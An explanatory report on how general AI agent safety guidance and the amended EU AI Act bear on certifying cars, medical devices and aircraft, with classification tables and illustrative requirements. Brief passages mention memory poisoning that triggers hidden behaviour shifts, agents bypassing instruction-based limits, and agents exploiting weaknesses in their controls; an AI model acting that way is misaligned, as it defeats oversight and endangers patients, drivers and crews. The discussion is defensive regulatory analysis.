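# Applying general AI agent safety standards in vehicle, medical device and aviation certification

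## AI agents, general guidance and product approval

Before a car, medical device or aircraft can be sold, an authority, an independent body or the manufacturer itself must certify that it meets the safety rules for its class. Those rules were developed for hardware and for software that stays the same until the manufacturer changes it. Governments have recently begun to publish safety advice for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction, often using outside tools. The advice covers agents in every sector, so a manufacturer that puts one into a car, a patient monitor or a cockpit has to find out which parts of the advice are binding and what happens to the product's certificate when the agent's behaviour changes.

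### What an AI agent is

A manufacturer might sell an AI assistant as part of its product. It pays another company for access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products, rather than training its own. The manufacturer's software around the model gives it three tools: one to read the product's sensors, one to search documents online, and one to change a setting on the product. Notes from each session go into a memory that the assistant consults in the next session.

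In a car, an AI agent might check the battery, find a charger and change the route. On a patient monitor, it might read the vital signs, look up the patient's drugs and propose a new alarm limit. In a cockpit, it might compare the weather with the fuel state and suggest a diversion.

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agent systems by structure. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes them as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by behaviour,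 as systems that break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside software, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things outside themselves, and adjust their plans in light of the results. The assistant fits both descriptions. The EU AI Act has no separate legal category for agents, but the assistant meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it chooses its own steps. An assistant that can read a patient monitor but not alter it has a small action-space, however much autonomy it has.

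*Operationalising Trust*, a white paper from the appliedAI Institute for Europe on running agents under the AI Act, warns that the notes stored in an agent's memory grow over time, that it is hard to tell which will matter later, and that a false note can compound an error. The institute advises against memory where consistency matters more than personalisation. That seems to be the case for most certified products.

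Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law treats the model and the agent as distinct objects, so the model's supplier and the agent's maker can be separate legal entities with different duties. An assessor examining the car, monitor or aircraft deals with the agent's maker, even though much of the agent's behaviour comes from the model's supplier.

### General guidance and sector regulation

General ("horizontal") guidance consists of rules or advice on AI for all sectors, while sector ("vertical") regulation is law for one class of product. Some general guidance is itself law, most notably the EU AI Act, but much of the guidance specific to agents is advice. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the Singapore framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. NIST's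 *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is a programme to produce "voluntary guidelines" to inform standards that industry will then write, so a NIST guideline is at least two steps away from any certificate.

Voluntary advice has no legal effect in a certification scheme because the assessor works from a fixed set of requirements. EU vehicle law is the clearest example. Regulation 2018/858 (consolidated text, European Union, 2024) requires vehicles to comply with the acts listed in one of its annexes and, with certain exceptions, bars member states from impeding the sale or registration of vehicles that comply. An approval authority therefore cannot refuse approval solely because a car's assistant lacks the change-review process that IMDA recommends, unless a listed act requires that process.

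Advice can acquire legal force in several ways. The legislator can write it into law; for vehicles, the European Commission can add an act to the list through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given by an EU law. A standards body can turn the advice into a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the law behind it. Until then, Nannini and colleagues stress, the maker must prove compliance directly against the law's broad requirements, even if it has followed the draft standard closely. A regulator can also adopt the advice, for instance by making it a condition of approval.

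US law also requires each federal vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms", according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Advice to review changes in proportion to their risk would need substantial rewriting to meet these requirements.

Voluntary documents can have legal consequences outside certification. SEMA, a US trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, warns its members that if a product falls short of an industry standard, the company may be exposed to product liability and NHTSA could deem the product unsafe. The warning concerns standards for things like wheels. Guidance on agents would have a similar effect only once courts and regulators regarded it as normal practice.

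When general and sector rules are both binding, they may overlap or conflict. *Innovation, AI, Technical Regulation and Trade* (Lund, 2023), a study for Sweden's National Board of Trade, drew on interviews with companies and regulators in vehicles, medical devices and communications technology. Companies could not tell whether the AI Act, then still a proposal, would cover their products, or whether it would duplicate or contradict their sector's rules. Their practical examples included software updates.

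### Forms of approval

Five forms of approval matter for the three sectors.

| Form | Who decides | On what evidence | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval (EU vehicles) | A national approval authority | Tests and document checks, largely by a technical service | Every vehicle of the type |
| EU conformity assessment (medical devices, high-risk AI systems) | The maker, with a notified body where the law demands one | Technical documentation, test results, often an audit of the maker's quality system | The product as documented, for its intended purpose |
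| US premarket review (medical devices) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Proof of safety and effectiveness, or a comparison with a device already on sale | The device as submitted, for its intended use |
| Aircraft design certification | An aviation authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | The design; each aircraft needs its own certificate as well |
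| US self-certification (vehicles) | The maker | Any reasonable basis, such as analysis, tests or simulation | Each vehicle, against the federal standards that apply to it |

In type approval, the authority certifies a type of vehicle, system or component and designates the organisations, called technical services, that carry out tests and inspections. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, certifying that it matches the approved type and complies with all the rules that applied, in the regulation's words, "at the time of its production". When the European Union (2018) adopted the regulation, it also called for mandatory periodic audits of whether products still conform. The German car makers' association VDA adds that member states must now spot-check approved vehicles, whereas the older procedure mainly involved prototypes. Auditors and inspectors compare a car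 with its papers, which works well as long as the papers describe everything that determines how the car behaves.

Conformity assessment belongs to the EU's general product-safety system, which spans more than 70 laws on goods from toys to pressure vessels. The maker compiles the technical file, follows the procedure in the relevant law, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk medical devices, an organisation designated by an EU state, known as a notified body, must first examine the maker's work. The AI Act relies more on the maker's own assessment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that AI providers mostly classify their own systems, identify their own duties and judge whether they have met them, and that outside assessment is the exception.

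FDA review of medical devices has two main routes. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), and a PMA file contains manufacturing sections, laboratory studies and clinical investigations, according to Penn State's advice to researchers. The other route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) standard as comparative, whereas PMA relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. The 510(k) route usually doesn't require clinical data and is much faster and cheaper than PMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. The evidence required for a patient monitor that contains the assistant could therefore differ greatly depending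 on whether a comparable older device exists.

Aviation authorities approve the design and each individual aircraft separately. The applicant and the authority first settle which requirements apply to the design and how the applicant will show compliance with each. If the authority accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft then needs a certificate of airworthiness, which confirms that it conforms to the certified design and is in a condition for safe operation. Later changes to the design need separate approval.

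In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. There is no type approval, but NHTSA checks compliance afterwards through a testing programme it has run since 1968. The test procedures in the federal standards govern the agency's own testing, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice, and makers need not design vehicles so that those tests can be run on them. Equipment outside the federal standards needs no certification, so if no standard covers the car's assistant, the maker can sell it without certifying it. The maker must still notify owners and provide a remedy if a safety defect is found.

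### How an agent can depart from what was assessed

All five forms assume that the units in use match what was assessed. EU vehicle law makes this a legal duty, and a vehicle that deviates from its approval certificate by more than the rules permit is non-compliant. The assumption is reasonable for physical goods. Lund observes that a product without software or connectivity has relatively stable features, which an authority can verify against fixed requirements, whereas software and connectivity can alter a product's properties throughout its life. Manufacturers have updated software in certified products for years, and each sector has rules for such changes. An agent can depart from its assessed state in five ways, only one of which resembles the updates those rules were written for.

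When a manufacturer updates its own product, it rewrites the assistant's instructions or corrects a fault, tests the new version and releases it on a known date. Even then, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. IMDA suggests a lighter review for small wording changes in an agent's instructions, but also warns that small modifications can cascade as a system grows more complex.

When the company that runs the foundation model retrains or replaces it, the assistant may plan differently or choose other tools, even though the maker's own code has not changed. Unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice, the maker may learn of the change from its customers. IMDA treats a model update as a material change that may need a full review. It is also unclear how much the maker would know about the new model, since NIST was still asking in its request for information what documentation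 from model developers would help the makers of agents manage security risks.

Learning in use means the system adjusts its model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, using data it receives in service. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory could then come to behave differently. If the original assessment did not foresee and test this, Nannini and colleagues regard any resulting change in behaviour as a possible "substantial modification", the AI Act's term for an unplanned change after sale that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The example assistant would learn in this sense only if someone retrained its model on customers' sessions.

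An agent's memory and tools can change without retraining. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes certificates for how independently an agent acts, gives the example of an agent that gains a tool for manipulating a database. The agent then meets more situations in which it may need a user's approval, so its old certificate may no longer hold. Some agents can even connect to tools outside their original catalogue while running. Memory changes an agent's behaviour more slowly. Notes from a hundred sessions may lead an assistant to propose looser alarm limits than it did on its first day, and an attacker who plants a false note can cause a shift that stays hidden until particular conditions trigger it. Nannini and colleagues treat choosing among documented tools as normal operation, provided that the maker foresaw, tested and documented it, so not every such difference means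 that the agent no longer matches what was certified.

An AI agent's behaviour can change when its surroundings change, even if its model, code, tools and memory stay the same. For example, a city may adopt a new road layout, a hospital may begin to treat a different group of patients, or a website that the agent searches may start to return different documents. IMDA includes such changes among the events that should prompt a review. They involve no new release, so there is no version number or date to show when the old test results stopped applying.

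Behaviour drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that no planned release accounts for. Any of these sources can cause it except the maker's own planned update. Drift is hard to detect because a generative model can give different answers to the same request. Nannini and colleagues argue that a maker cannot distinguish ordinary variation from a real shift without versioned records of the agent's tools, memory and policy settings. To investigate a complaint about one car's assistant, the manufacturer would need to know which model version was running, which tools were available and what notes were in the memory at the time. The supplier may hold the record of the model version.

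## Working out which rules apply under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main safety duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A manufacturer that builds an agent into a product has to find out whether the agent is high-risk and, if so, whether the manufacturer's duties come from the Act itself or from the law for that type of product. Both answers depend on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections, A and B.

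The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act. It moved one product law between the two sections, redefined "safety component" and postponed the high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of those duties would have applied. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes marked up in the Act's text.

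### Classifying an agent

For an agent in a product, the classification comes down to four questions:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. Is it a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product?
3. Does that law require an outside body to assess the product before sale?
4. Is the law in Section A or Section B?

Three yeses make the agent high-risk. The section then determines where its duties come from.

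Any agent built on a foundation model will count as an AI system, because the Act's definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies that a notified body is competent to assess, but this code does not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

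Deciding whether an agent is a product or a safety component usually takes more work. Some agents are products in their own right, such as diagnostic software that is itself a medical device, and do not have to meet the safety-component test. An agent inside a larger product counts only if it is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), this means that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The Omnibus's recitals add that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

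The exclusion has less effect than it appears to, because under Article 6(1b) a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless. The provider has some control over whether its system has a safety purpose, since it decides what the system is for, but it doesn't have that control over the consequences of failure. The Council presidency expected the new wording to "clearly reduce" the number of high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a negotiating note that shares its title with the final law. A reduction seems likely for simple components, but it is much harder to show that no failure could hurt anyone when an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned.

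Sector law determines whether an outside body must assess the product. Vehicles, aircraft and most medical devices need outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes the exception for medical devices that makers may certify themselves as narrow. The Omnibus added another exception. If a product needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, that requirement does not make the agent inside it high-risk.

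Some sector laws let manufacturers that apply harmonised standards assess their own products instead of hiring an outside assessor (a notified body), and Article 43(3) preserves that choice even when the AI system is high-risk. To assess its own product, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

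An agent can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emotion recognition, so a car assistant that inferred the driver's mood from their face could be high-risk even if it had no safety function. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

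A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the start date can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with a nearly finished medical device therefore has a reason to launch before August 2028.

### Section A: the Act applies directly

Section A now contains eleven laws. They cover medical devices, in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), radio equipment, toys, lifts, recreational boats, pressure equipment, gas appliances, cableways, protective equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A high-risk agent in one of these products must meet Articles 8 to 15 of the Act as well as the law covering that product.

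| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 8: compliance | Meet the other requirements in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art |
| 9: risk management | Identify, reduce and review risks throughout the system's life; test before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| 10: data | Control the origin, preparation and suitability of training, validation and test data, and examine them for bias |
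| 11: documentation | Keep a technical file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge compliance |
| 12: records | Log relevant events automatically while the system operates |
| 13: information for users | Give the organisation using the system instructions, including its capabilities and limits |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and resist relying on it too readily |
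| 15: performance | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

These requirements are broad, but some suit agents fairly well. Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds", which makes sense for software that can answer the same request differently each time. The maker of the patient monitor could set a maximum rate at which its assistant proposes an unsafe alarm limit in simulated sessions, though the Act does not specify the rate.

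Article 10 is harder to comply with, because the maker of an agent typically buys access to a foundation model and never sees its training data. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring the maker and its supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus made it possible to fine breaches of this duty. The duty does not cover tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models.

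Manufacturers of Section A products follow their sector's conformity assessment, which must include the AI Act's requirements, so they do not need a separate certificate under the Act. Article 8(2) lets them put the AI evidence into the technical file they already keep. The requirements of the Act and sector law still overlap. For example, medical device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks and run a quality system, and they must check whether each also satisfies the Act.

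The Omnibus therefore added Article 2(13) to the Act, which lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It can do so where a Section A law gives equivalent or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify which systems and duties are affected, and on what conditions, by 2 August 2027. For medical devices, quality management seems a plausible candidate for such a limit. Duties with no counterpart in the sector law would still have to apply.

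The adopted Article 2(13) requires the Commission to exercise this power through "delegated acts in accordance with Article 97". Article 97 now lists the power among those it governs, and Recital 5 also refers to delegated acts. Commentators have often described the legal form wrongly. After negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that the Commission would use implementing acts, while techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached* referred to "delegated implementing acts", which do not exist. The confusion probably comes from the April drafts, which did provide for implementing acts.

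The choice between implementing and delegated acts affects who can stop the Commission. A committee of member-state representatives controls implementing acts. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopts the acts on the last permitted day, manufacturers may not know which duties they can drop until February 2028, six months before the full set applies.

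### Section B: the duties arrive through sector law

Section B covers motor vehicles, civil aviation, marine equipment, railways and, since July 2026, machinery. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk agents in these products from most of the Act. The classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies, as do a new article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws.

Articles 102 to 109 place duties on the Commission, not on manufacturers. When the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components under the sector laws, it must take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account. Article 107 adds this duty to the vehicle approval regulation (2018/858), Article 109 adds it to the general vehicle safety regulation, and Article 108 adds it to aviation law. The Omnibus extended the duty to further parts of aviation law.

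"Take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply". The Commission could consider the Act's logging requirement and decide that existing vehicle rules already cover logging. Under the recital on aviation, it should also respect the sector's technical specificities and leave existing authorities and assessment procedures alone. There is also no deadline for adding the requirements to vehicle or aviation rules. Two years after the Act became law, the recitals say only that sector rules will incorporate them "in due course". Besides the AI Act itself, the Omnibus amended the aviation and machinery regulations but no vehicle law, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

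For now, an authority approving a car can demand compliance with whatever vehicle law says about the driver's controls, but not with Article 14 on human oversight. Taylor Wessing (2025) described the position before the amendment in similar terms, and added that it may cover innocuous-looking components, functions and services as well as obvious safety technology, if type-approval rules specifically regulate them.

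Manufacturers of Section B products also cannot use Article 25(4) to demand technical access from their suppliers. A carmaker, for example, must negotiate for access with the company that supplies its foundation model. The Act's separate duties on suppliers of general-purpose models still apply, because they concern the model rather than the car.

Machinery moved to Section B on stricter terms. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect Articles 8 to 15 as well as the Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties start for Section A products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can rely on those written for the AI Act. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have no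 such deadline and no comparable list of what their sector rules must contain.

### Five uses of the same agent

The assistant introduced earlier gets a different answer in each product.

| Use | Safety component or product? | High-risk? | Where its AI duties come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience assistant in a car | No, provided that its failure cannot endanger anyone | No | The Act's general provisions, such as transparency |
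| Driving function | Yes | Yes, Section B | Vehicle approval rules |
| Diagnostic device | Yes, the software is the device | Yes, Section A, unless the maker may certify it alone | The Act, from 2 August 2028 |
| Cockpit aid | Yes, if a bad suggestion could endanger the flight | Yes, Section B | Aviation rules |
| Robot controller | Yes, if a malfunction could injure someone | Only if machinery law requires outside assessment; Section B | The Machinery Regulation |

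In the car, the assistant's legal class depends on which settings it can change. An assistant that finds chargers, alters the route and adjusts the cabin temperature provides user assistance and convenience. If the maker also lets it switch driver-assistance features on and off, a malfunction could cause a crash, so the assistant becomes a safety component even if the maker still markets it as a convenience. A software update that adds one tool could therefore change the class of the whole agent.

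The convenience assistant is also subject to more of the Act than the driving function. The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems. An assistant that is not high-risk therefore remains subject to the general provisions, including Article 50, which requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The far more dangerous driving function falls outside Article 50 and is governed by vehicle law.

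Diagnostic software is the simplest case because it is itself the medical device. Its maker cannot use the exclusion for convenience and user assistance, which concerns safety components. The exclusion does not cover the assistant on the patient monitor either. The assistant is a component, but a bad alarm limit could leave a deteriorating patient unnoticed.

The Act gives the maker of the cockpit aid little support for arguing that a wrong suggestion endangers nobody because a pilot reviews each one. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only prepare or check human work, but it covers only the uses in Annex III, not product safety components. Pilots may also be short of time when they need to divert, which is when they would be most inclined to accept the suggestion. The maker would be safer assuming that the aid is high-risk and looking to aviation law for its duties.

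The robot controller is the hardest of the five to classify. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for certain listed categories, and the AI entries in that list cover safety functions with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) argues that the regulation's AI rules miss systems whose training has finished, a gap it considers especially relevant in practice. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German testing companies, produced the study for the debate on the Omnibus. On this reading, a controller with a fixed model may need no outside assessment, and so may not be high-risk. An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions is harder to classify because its behaviour can evolve while its model stays fixed, and the laws do not specify whether this counts as self-evolving behaviour.

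### The dispute over Annex I

The split between Sections A and B became the most contested part of the Omnibus. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) had already recommended relying more on sector law by moving "from an annex I A to an annex I B logic". In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B.

Industry associations supported the transfer. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, made their fullest case in its *Q&A* (2026). It argued that every high-risk requirement would remain and only the procedure would change, and that cars and aircraft showed the approach could work. Keeping Section A, it said, would leave manufacturers with two sets of duties and conflicting definitions. For instance, medical device law uses "significant change" where the AI Act uses "substantial modification",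 so a software update might need approval under one law but not the other. DIGITALEUROPE also pointed to the shortage of notified bodies qualified under both regimes.

DIGITALEUROPE is right that the definitions of change conflict, and this matters a great deal for agents. Two of its other arguments are weaker. It claimed that manufacturers must run two separate assessments that "cannot be merged into one", but later in the same document it acknowledged that Article 43(3) puts the AI requirements inside the sector's assessment. It contrasted the Act's duty to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" with medical law's acceptance of risks that a clinical benefit justifies, but Article 9 of the Act also accepts residual risk that the provider judges acceptable. The two laws may still lead to different decisions, but they conflict less than DIGITALEUROPE suggested.

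DIGITALEUROPE estimated the burden at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million manufacturers, and initial costs at almost €600,000 for a company of 50 people that adds an AI safety component. The €31 billion averages about €14,000 per manufacturer, so the €600,000 figure can apply to only a small minority. A transfer to Section B would also not save the full €600,000 if the requirements stayed the same, as DIGITALEUROPE maintained they would. Yet when machinery moved, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) described up to €600,000 of a typical small company's first-year costs as duplication that the deal had removed.

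Opponents feared a period with no AI rules. TÜV AI.Lab searched the twelve laws then in Section A and found AI-specific requirements only in the Machinery Regulation. The recitals of the new Toy Safety Regulation, for example, leave AI risks to the AI Act. TÜV AI.Lab estimated that legislators could not finish amending the sector laws before 2028 or 2029 and that the new duties would not bind manufacturers until the early or mid-2030s, leaving a gap of five to ten years. Sector rules might never be adopted, because Parliament's text did not oblige anyone to write them.

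Thirty-two organisations, including consumer groups, doctors, hospitals and testing bodies, made a similar argument in the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They added that rewriting about a dozen laws would create diverging requirements across sectors, which would defeat the purpose of simplification.

DIGITALEUROPE replied, correctly, that the testing industry stood to gain from mandatory assessments, although DIGITALEUROPE's own members would benefit from avoiding them. Its better argument was that TÜV AI.Lab had assumed the EU would amend each law through the full legislative process, whereas Parliament wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, which are faster. DIGITALEUROPE also noted that the high-risk duties were about to be postponed, which would leave time to adapt the sector laws.

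Cars and aircraft provide evidence for both sides of the debate over moving other sectors to Section B. These sectors have demanding approval schemes, so they are still regulated even though they are outside the Act's direct reach. But they have been in Section B since 2024 and still lack the AI requirements that the Commission must consider under the Act. Without a deadline for adding AI requirements, a transfer can leave a long gap even when everyone agrees that the requirements should follow.

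Member states mostly sided with the opponents. A mid-April paper from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded "no support" for such a radical change to the Act's structure. The 28 April talks with Parliament collapsed at about 2 a.m. the next day, and IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* identified the proposed transfer as the sticking point. Germany, meanwhile, was pressing for more relief for industry from the Act.

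Two days later the Council presidency asked governments what further concessions to Parliament they would accept. It had already offered six, including the power to limit duplicated duties and the revised definition of a safety component. It now suggested several more options, including one that extended that power to Articles 17 to 25 and gave the Commission a deadline, and another that moved only machinery to Section B. The final law contains both. It also replaced implementing acts with delegated acts, which gave Parliament a veto. It omits one of the original six concessions, a clarification that providers need not examine risks that their system's intended purpose manifestly does not pose.

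Industry therefore won the transfer for machinery, a narrower definition, the choice of assessment procedure and a promise of guidelines by August 2027 on combining the two sets of procedures. Its opponents kept the other eleven laws in Section A. They also won safeguards for machinery that address much of TÜV AI.Lab's objection, since the Commission must write the new requirements and they must apply by a set date. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* still criticised the transfer for pushing AI in machinery away from the Act's common rules. The Commission has about two years for work that TÜV AI.Lab expected to take at least five, so machinery will be an early test of the two forecasts.

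Medical device makers were the main losers in industry. MedTech Europe, their trade association, attributed the outcome to the Council's insistence on parallel requirements. They may still get what they wanted, because the Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices and in vitro diagnostics to Section B as part of a wider revision of the laws for those products. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a July letter from consumer, health and standards organisations, urged legislators to reject that part of the revision and objected to reopening a question they had just settled. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the revision in December 2026. A company planning a diagnostic agent for 2028 should prepare to meet Articles 8 to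 15 directly, although those duties could still be applied through medical device law instead.

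## Turning general guidance into requirements an assessor can check

The AI Act and the sector laws set broad duties but contain little about what an agent may do with its tools. Voluntary guidance is more detailed, but it was written mainly for offices and software companies. Anyone who wants to use it in a certification scheme has to rewrite it first, because an assessor needs requirements that a product either meets or fails.

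### What the guidance contains

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The agents it describes write code, manage calendars and shop. NIST also planned sessions to hear about obstacles in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury lists these sectors as financial services, health care and education, which leaves out vehicles and aviation.

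Much of NIST's work on agents since then concerns identity, meaning how a computer system recognises an agent and decides what it may do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations should grant agents access to data and tools, record whom they act for, and log their actions. The paper covers only uses inside businesses. NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre behind the paper, has since published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* warns against sharing passwords with agents and giving them broad access. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

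The most concrete US text is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say some may also suit organisations that deploy them. The practices include giving an agent only the access its task requires, building a way to stop it quickly, and running drills. The agencies also advise expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the organisations' controls.

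The NIST centre that runs the Initiative has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although the *Key Practices* appeared in October. The centre seems unlikely to produce versions for cars or aircraft soon.

In its broader framework, Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, build in technical controls and prepare users. Each agent should have only the tools it needs and its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent. A human should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over limits written into the agent's instructions, which the agent may bypass or "forget".

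ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that companies can be certified as meeting. ISO describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an organisation's AI management system. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action among the standard's contents. The standard applies to all kinds of AI and predates most guidance on agents.

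### Separating process from conduct

An assessor reads records and interviews staff to check the clauses about how an organisation works, and tests or inspects the product to check the clauses about what it can do.

| Clause | Source | Concerns | What an assessor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for the agent to particular teams | IMDA | Process | Organisation charts, decision records |
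| Run incident drills | NIST, NSA and CISA | Process | Drill reports and the changes that followed |
| Audit the AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Internal audit reports |
| Block forbidden tools in software | IMDA | Conduct | Attempts to make the agent use them |
| Be able to stop the agent rapidly | NIST, NSA and CISA | Conduct | Time from the stop command to the last action |
| Link each action to the agent's identity | Booth and colleagues | Conduct | Logs from a test run |

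Human approval requires both that the product wait for an answer and that somebody make sure the reviewers are paying attention. IMDA suggests training reviewers, then tracking how often they reject proposals and how long they take to respond, since very quick approvals and few rejections may mean that they have stopped reading the requests.

The process half of that clause is easier to apply in some of the three sectors than in others. Airlines train their pilots and can review their decisions. Hospitals do the same for nurses, though the device maker has little say in it. In a car, the reviewer is the driver, a customer whom the carmaker neither employs nor trains, so a requirement for cars has to work even if the driver never reads the manual.

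### Six steps from clause to requirement

1. **Find the hazard.** Work out what harm the clause is meant to prevent. If it addresses only leaked data or lost money, look for the physical harm that the same fault could cause.
2. **State it for the sector's use.** Replace general words such as "sensitive action" with particular actions of the product, in particular conditions.
3. **Set a measurable limit.** Choose a number, or a condition that is either true or false.
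4. **Name the evidence.** Specify the test, inspection or record that shows whether the product keeps to the limit.
5. **Name who checks.** Give the task to a body with the legal power to examine that evidence.
6. **Say what happens on failure.** Specify what the product must do when it cannot keep to the limit in service, and what the assessor does if it fails the test.

The advice to give an agent only the access it needs shows why the second and third steps matter. Two assessors could disagree about what the agent needs, and Booth and colleagues themselves asked how anyone can decide this when an agent's actions are hard to predict. The question is easier to answer in certification, because a certified product has a stated purpose. Its maker can list the tools that serve that purpose, and the requirement can prohibit the agent from using any others.

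IMDA notes that agents in complex settings need permissions that change with context. A certified product can allow this if the rule for changing the permissions is fixed and tested. For example, a car's assistant might be allowed to change the display layout only when the car is stationary.

### Permissions and approval in three products

One of the most common pieces of advice is to limit an agent's permissions and have a human approve irreversible actions. IMDA's examples of these actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The table applies the advice to a car agent that chooses manoeuvres on a motorway, an infusion pump agent that proposes changes to a drug's flow rate, and a cockpit aid that proposes diversions. The limits in the table are illustrative and do not come from any regulation.

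| Step | Car | Infusion pump | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A wrong manoeuvre causes a crash | An overdose enters the bloodstream and cannot be taken back | The crew follows a poor suggestion until the fuel left rules out better airports |
| Rule for this use | The agent requests manoeuvres; separate software rejects unsafe ones | The agent proposes a rate; a nurse confirms it | The agent proposes a route; only the crew can activate it |
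| Measurable limit | No lane change that leaves a gap of under 2 seconds to another vehicle | No change without a recorded confirmation, and no rate above the prescribed maximum | Each suggestion appears at least 10 minutes before the crew must decide |
| Evidence | Simulation and track tests in which the agent requests forbidden manoeuvres | Attempts to change the rate without confirmation; timed trials with nurses | Simulator sessions with crews; inspection of the connections to the autopilot |
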